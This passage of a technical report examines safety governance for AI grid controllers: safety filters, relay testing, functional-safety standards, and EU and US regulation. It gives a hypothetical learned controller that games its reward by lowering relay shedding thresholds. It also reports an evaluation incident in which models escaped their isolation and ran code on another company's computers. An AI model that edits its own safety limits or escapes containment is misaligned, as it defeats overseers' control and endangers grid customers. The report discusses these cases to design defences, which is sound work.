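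Other work on robots and simulated control tasks supports this. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that a policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides when it trains with the filter it will later use. *FAITH* (2026) reports that removing the filter's effect from training lowered performance and slightly reduced safety.

The theorem is harder to apply to a grid than to a car. The filter has no safe state to check for that is as simple as a stopped car, because shutting down a grid causes a blackout. Nobody can calculate the largest invariant set of a national grid exactly. The theorem also assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time, so the state that the policy observes would have to include inertia and the layout of the grid.

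### Faults that the filter hides

A policy trained behind a safety filter can be unsafe without it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends training this way but warns that the policy may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured the effect in a game where competing snakes try not to crash. All the trained policies did about equally well with the filter on, but when it was off, the policy trained without a filter did better than every policy trained with one, including those that had lost 100 points for each blocked action.

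A policy's reliance on the filter matters because filters sometimes fail. Suppose the policy issues 21,600 commands a day and the filter fails on one in 10,000, for instance by missing its deadline. Suppose also that these failures are independent of the policy's errors. If the policy proposes an unsafe action once in 10,000 commands, an unsafe action reaches the grid about every 13 years. If the policy relies on the filter and proposes one once in ten commands, an unsafe action reaches the grid every four or five days. A log of the grid's behaviour would look the same in both cases until the filter failed.

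It is also too optimistic to assume that slow filter calculations and unsafe proposals occur independently. The voltage filter of Albustami and colleagues took longest to calculate during the steepest part of a disturbance, when a policy is most likely to propose an unsafe action.

Engineers can detect a policy's dependence on its safety filter by running the policy without the filter in a simulator and by recording how often the filter intervenes on the real grid. They can also reduce this dependence during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that policies had come to rely too heavily on the filter when it was suddenly switched off, and proposed applying it less and less often so that the policy learns from its own mistakes. For a grid controller, this gradual removal is acceptable only in simulation.

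### Conditions unlike the training data

A learned policy and its safety filter can both be weakest when the grid is in most trouble. A policy that always trains behind an effective filter gets no training data from outside the safe set, so if a large fault pushes frequency to 49.0 Hz, its output is an extrapolation. The filter's proof may not cover that state either. Albustami and colleagues' theorem covers only grids that start inside the safe set, and they left two substations out of their voltage tests because the voltage there was already below the limit at the start.

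Learned safety checks have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues describe measurements that cover active currents from 0 to 20 A in one direction. Charging reverses the current, so it appears to fall outside their classifier's training data.

A program can compare each measurement with the range of the training data and hand control to the fallback controller when a measurement falls outside that range. This works well for single quantities, such as a voltage or a current, but it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as low inertia together with a line out of service and a nearly empty battery.

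### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to plan for several errors at once. In the example at the start of this section, reserve had to replace a 1.5 GW loss within 5.1 seconds. Suppose that inertia may be 10% lower than estimated, the response starts 0.5 seconds late and the frequency reading may be wrong by 0.02 Hz. Once the reserve starts responding, it then has 3.5 seconds to replace the loss, so it must increase its output 47% faster. That may rule out most steam turbines and require the operator to buy batteries.

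Adding up the worst cases is pessimistic if the errors are independent, because they will rarely all occur together. But some errors make others worse. Low inertia deepens the frequency drop, makes every delay more harmful and lets a control loop become unstable at shorter delays. Planning for the combination seems right when errors interact like this.

The cost of a hard reserve requirement is easier to calculate. If fast reserve costs €10 per megawatt per hour, closing the 0.5 GW gap in the earlier example costs €5,000 an hour, or about €44 million a year. If a blackout costs €1 billion, as assumed earlier, the extra reserve is worthwhile if it prevents at least one blackout every 23 years. Actual savings from thinner margins can be larger than this. NESO expected to save £96 million a year by lowering its minimum inertia, so the pressure to run close to the limit will come from grid operators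 as well as from software.

Slower action near the limits gives sensors time to settle and makes chattering less likely. Reducing α is a risky way to slow it. Halving α halves the shortage that the filter permits, but with three layers it makes the possible violation from a missed update eight times as large. A safer way is to limit how fast the learned controller may change its own commands near the limits, while leaving the filter free to correct them at full speed. The controller will then sometimes fail to follow a sudden change in solar output, and the operator will have to pay another plant to compensate.

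## Who may change the rules, and how they are tested

Designers of AI controllers sometimes call their safety rules immutable. The term is more useful if it means that nothing the controller does can alter the rules, but named people can revise them through a slow, recorded procedure. Rules that nobody could revise would be dangerous on a grid, because the mix of generators keeps changing and old rules stop fitting it.

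A safety constraint is hard only if the controller cannot change it. Suppose a learned controller loses reward for every disconnected customer and can change the relay settings. It could lower the first shedding stage from 48.8 to 48.0 Hz, and its reward might improve for years because moderate frequency dips would no longer disconnect anyone. The next large fault would then take frequency down to 48.0 Hz before the relays disconnected any load.

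People can also be tempted to loosen safety limits to save money, so their changes should be slowed down too. NESO's money-saving proposal to lower Britain's minimum inertia had to go through the regulator, an outside reviewer and a consultation. A dispatch program could find the same saving in minutes, but it should at most be able to suggest the change.

### Old settings on a grid with less inertia

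In the earlier load-shedding example, the 30 GW system loses 6 GW of generation. The table repeats that example with solar panels and batteries replacing rotating machines and the relays left unchanged.

| H | Initial rate of fall | Lowest frequency | Stages that act | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.25 Hz per second | 48.53 Hz | 3 | 6.3 GW |
| 2 s | 2.5 Hz per second | 48.40 Hz | 3 | 6.3 GW |
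| 1.5 s | 3.3 Hz per second | 48.28 Hz | 4 | 8.7 GW |
| 1 s | 5 Hz per second | 48.03 Hz | 5 | 11.1 GW |

With H = 1 s, frequency has already passed the next three settings by the time the first breakers open, so the relays disconnect nearly twice as much load as the generation lost. The surplus generation then raises frequency by more than 4 Hz per second. Frequency passes 50 Hz in under half a second, far too fast for governors to stop it. Generators may then disconnect because frequency is too high, even though every relay operated as set.

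At H = 1.5 s, engineers can fix this by cutting the operating time from 0.15 to 0.10 seconds, which brings the scheme back to shedding three stages and 6.3 GW. At H = 1 s, the faster equipment still sheds 8.7 GW, so planners would also have to change the settings, resize the stages or pay for more inertia.

NERC's 2026 reliability review found that new and emerging risks are reducing the margin for error, according to the American Public Power Association. Regulators have been revising the rules in response. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) is part of a programme of new standards for solar farms, batteries and similar plants. The programme is so large that FERC had NERC submit the standards in three batches.

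### Scheduled reviews

In North America, planning coordinators, the organisations that plan the transmission grid in each area, are responsible for designing load shedding, while in the EU this falls to the transmission operators. The table compares their duties under NERC's PRC-006-5 and *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196*.

| | North America | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Planners update their database of the shedding scheme | Local companies report each frequency setting and the share of netted demand it disconnects |
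| Every five years | Planners simulate the whole programme | Operators review the whole defence plan |
| Earlier review | After certain events | Before any substantial change in the grid's configuration |

When an event exposes a fault in an American scheme, planners have one year to assess what happened. Within two years of the event, they must simulate the design again and, if it fails, draw up a corrective plan with a schedule. The standard sets no deadline for finishing the work. Planners must also answer written comments from the companies that own the relays and lines, and say what they will change or why they won't, but hospitals and other customers have no such right.

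This duty to review applies only if part of the grid separates from the rest and its frequency then falls far enough to start load shedding. A frequency drop across an intact grid, like the British one in 2019, would not trigger the duty, nor would a steady fall in inertia between two scheduled assessments.

The European review has to consider how the network has developed, what new equipment can do, which large users have connected, and what tests, incidents and operating data have revealed. The duty to review before a substantial change to the "configuration of the grid" is valuable because it applies before anything has failed. But that phrase most naturally means lines and equipment, so it may not cover a new dispatch program, which could lower inertia on spring afternoons as much as closing several power stations would. A cautious operator would still review the plan before installing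 such a program.

A review every five years also can't keep up with a controller that someone retrains every month. The simplest protection is a hard constraint that ties dispatch to the latest assessment:

stored energy now ≥ lowest stored energy simulated

If planners tested the 30 GW system down to H = 2 s, the controller must keep at least 60 gigawatt-seconds in the rotors. It may lower inertia further only after people have simulated the lower level and, if necessary, changed the relays.

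The EU's list of protected loads has its own procedure, the regulatory approval described earlier.

### Testing the relays

A technician tests a load-shedding relay by feeding it an artificial voltage with a falling frequency and checking that it trips at the right frequency and quickly enough. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* requires both local grid companies and transmission operators to run these tests, but each country sets how often.

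The interval matters because a relay can fail without anyone noticing until the day it should act. If a relay has a constant, small chance λ of failing silently each year and technicians test it every T years, the average chance that it is dead when needed is:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

With λ = 1% and a test every six years, this is 3%. With yearly tests it is 0.5%.

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a device acting correctly when needed. It uses this kind of probability to grade equipment into four safety integrity levels. For devices that rarely have to act, level 1 allows a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and level 4 requires one below 1 in 10,000. Grid relays have their own product standards, but the same arithmetic applies. By this measure, the relay tested every six years falls in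 level 1 and the one tested yearly in level 2.

A stage made up of many relays is more dependable than any one of them. If 3% of 500 similar relays have failed, the stage still disconnects about 97% of its load, and the next stage can make up the rest. But a wrong setting copied to all 500 would disable the whole stage. A central neural network that replaced the relays would have the same weakness, because one fault in it would affect every breaker.

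These tests show that a relay acts at its setting, but not whether the setting is right. The Granada relay in the Iberian blackout might well have passed one, since it seems to have acted at its set voltage. Only a study that compares settings with the surrounding grid can find a wrong setting. Europe's yearly reports cover the load-shedding relays, so they would not have revealed a problem with a voltage relay at a generating plant.

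### AI under functional-safety standards

IEC 61508 predates the current generation of AI. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at every level except the lowest. A technical report that ISO and IEC published in 2024, TR 5469, is more detailed. It classifies AI partly by its relation to the safety function:

- The AI carries out the safety function, or part of it.
- Engineers use the AI only to develop the safety function.
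- The AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- The AI is outside and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two sufficiently.

A learned load-shedding controller carries out the safety function. A dispatch optimiser sends nothing to the relays, but it belongs in the third class if it can lower inertia or switch off demand on one shedding stage, because either changes what the relays achieve. It moves to the last class only if hard constraints on inertia and on the load in each stage prevent both effects. TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements, and ISO and IEC began work on a specification, TS 22440, to supply them.

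### Keeping protection separate

To separate protection from control, a load-shedding relay first needs its own frequency sensor, processor and backup power, so it can act even when the control centre's computers are off. Its measurements should not pass through any system the AI uses. Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026) describes studies in which manipulated data misled AI systems. Zonouz, who leads that research, wants a grid that keeps operating safely even if its AI fails or an attacker takes it over. For frequency, a relay with its own sensor meets that standard.

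Write access is harder to control. Many modern relays accept new settings over a network, which saves sending technicians to thousands of substations but also opens a path for software. A careful procedure for changing a setting might run as follows:

1. An engineer proposes the new value and gives a reason.
2. A second engineer simulates it on the faults that the scheme must survive.
3. A named manager approves it.
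4. A technician enables writing with a physical switch at the relay, loads the value and tests the relay.
5. A log that the AI can read but not edit records the old and new values, the names and the time.

This also slows urgent corrections. If someone finds a bad setting on 500 relays, site visits could take weeks, and the operator would have to hold extra reserve in the meantime.

The physical switch makes more sense for AI agents that run programs and use networks, like the one EPRI has shown running grid studies. It may seem excessive for a neural network that only outputs power levels, which cannot reach a relay. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* recounts a July 2026 incident during OpenAI's internal security evaluations, in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them and ran code on the computers of another company, Hugging Face. No utility was involved,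 but the incident is a good reason not to rely on software permissions alone.

Some engineers would allow AI in protection. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the IEEE committee that studies relays (PSRC), covers uses within protection and control, such as detecting high-impedance faults with neural networks. When a broken line falls on dry ground, for example, so little current may flow that an ordinary relay misses it, although the line can still start a fire or kill someone. A learned detector adds a capability that fixed relays lack, and a false alarm disconnects only one circuit. Neither argument applies to load shedding, where the fixed relay already measures the right quantity and an error can spread to the whole grid.

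A compromise is possible for settings that ought to vary with the season. Many digital relays can store several groups of settings, so engineers could simulate and approve one group for high inertia and another for low, and let a simple rule switch between them. Letting the learned controller do the switching would be a poor choice, because it would again control part of its own limits.

### When the model itself changes

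Even a utility that protects every relay setting can miss changes to its AI. According to Ampyx Cyber, a supplier's update can alter a tool's recommendations without going through the utility's change-approval process. NERC's security standard CIP-010 requires utilities to record the approved configuration of important computers and compare later changes with it, but an update may change a model's behaviour without changing anything in that record. Ampyx Cyber has an interest in the problem because it sells security services to utilities, but the gap it describes is plausible.

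The obvious remedy is to treat every new version of a model as a new controller. Engineers would run the old and new versions on the same simulated faults and examine every case in which they differ. They could then run the new version alongside the old for some weeks without letting the new one send commands. Some test cases should stay hidden from the developers, or they may fit the model to the test.

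Random testing can catch a bad update, but it can't replace the safety filter. Passing about 3,000 random scenarios without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a dispatch program that makes 288 decisions a day would still fail about twice a week.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus has delayed those duties, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review confirms that this date covers critical infrastructure. The Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk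 AI therefore does not yet bind grid operators.

It is still partly unsettled which systems count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to the section on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

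The draft defines a safety component narrowly. According to law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the system must directly protect the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or property damage. Systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost do not qualify. The company using the system must also be designated a critical entity by its government.

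The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of which grid systems are high-risk. A system that forecasts demand to optimise a grid is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. Forecasting imbalances is not high-risk either. The Commission accepts that an error could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but considers the link to harm too indirect. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. The page excludes anomaly detection that merely informs a human operator, though it is hard to see how the two differ.

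The table classifies the systems discussed earlier under the draft. All the classifications except the one in the first row are inferences, and a court might disagree with them.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | No | The Commission's own example |
| Dispatch optimiser with separate safety checks | Probably not | It optimises cost and does not itself protect the grid |
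| Learned AGC that sends commands directly | Unclear | It acts without review, but fixed relays remain behind it |
| Learned load shedding | Probably | It directly limits harm |
| Learned safety filter | Probably | It blocks harmful actions |
| Relay or filter with hand-written rules | No | It is not an AI system under the Act |

A dispatch optimiser is therefore probably not covered, as long as something else enforces the limits. This encourages keeping optimisation separate from enforcement, which is sensible. But it also exempts the optimiser's indirect effects, such as low inertia or a shedding stage with no load left to disconnect, which TR 5469 treats as a separate class. Even a firm that controls 1.5 GW of car chargers, as much as the largest unit in the earlier examples, is not covered if no government has designated it as critical.

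According to McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. The number of learned controllers the Act covers could depend on whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change.

### What US regulators have done

Federal regulators acted on AI in 2026 mainly because of the electricity it uses. In July, FERC directed NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The industry approved a draft in October. It covers sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load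 Reliability Requirements*). These standards govern data centres as customers of the grid and set no conditions for a learned controller that runs the grid.

The regional enforcement bodies have offered education on AI as a tool for operators. Texas RE (2026), the body for Texas, held a talk in March on uses of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks.

New York has gone further. In September, its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every AI system and provide their policies for using AI. They have 60 days to respond. Utility Dive reports that the commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI. Utilities must then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

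The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. Read literally, this covers the conventional optimisation programs that have dispatched power stations for decades. This breadth does little harm in an inventory, and it includes the dispatch optimisers that the EU's draft would leave out. But the order only requires disclosure, so it doesn't stop a utility from giving an AI access to its relays.

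### Are AI-specific rules necessary?

The case for relying on existing standards is that they govern results. Frequency must stay above the PRC-006-5 curve whether a person, a formula or a neural network chose the dispatch. Such rules don't need a definition of AI, a term New York and the Commission define very differently, and they don't go out of date when the technology changes. They also come with audits and enforcement. Despite the gap it identifies, Ampyx Cyber argues that utilities' existing change management provides a model for governing AI agents.

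That argument is strong for the relays, which respond to frequency regardless of what changed it, but weaker for the studies behind them. PRC-006-5 contains no test for the program that dispatches the grid between assessments. This was reasonable when operating habits changed slowly, but retraining can change them overnight. A standard that judges results also offers little protection against rare disasters, because a controller can comply for years before a fault exposes its flaws.

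Binding AI rules could close these gaps. A few specific duties within the existing reliability standards seem better than a broad law, which may burden harmless forecasting software while missing a dispatch program that weakens the relays. Operators would test each new model version before use, keep dispatch within the conditions that planners have simulated, and deny AI write access to protection settings. They would also keep enough records to reconstruct each decision, which most utilities apparently cannot do today.

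NERC can write reliability standards quickly when FERC insists. It filed the data-centre standards about four months after FERC's order, which weakens the usual objection that standards take years to write.
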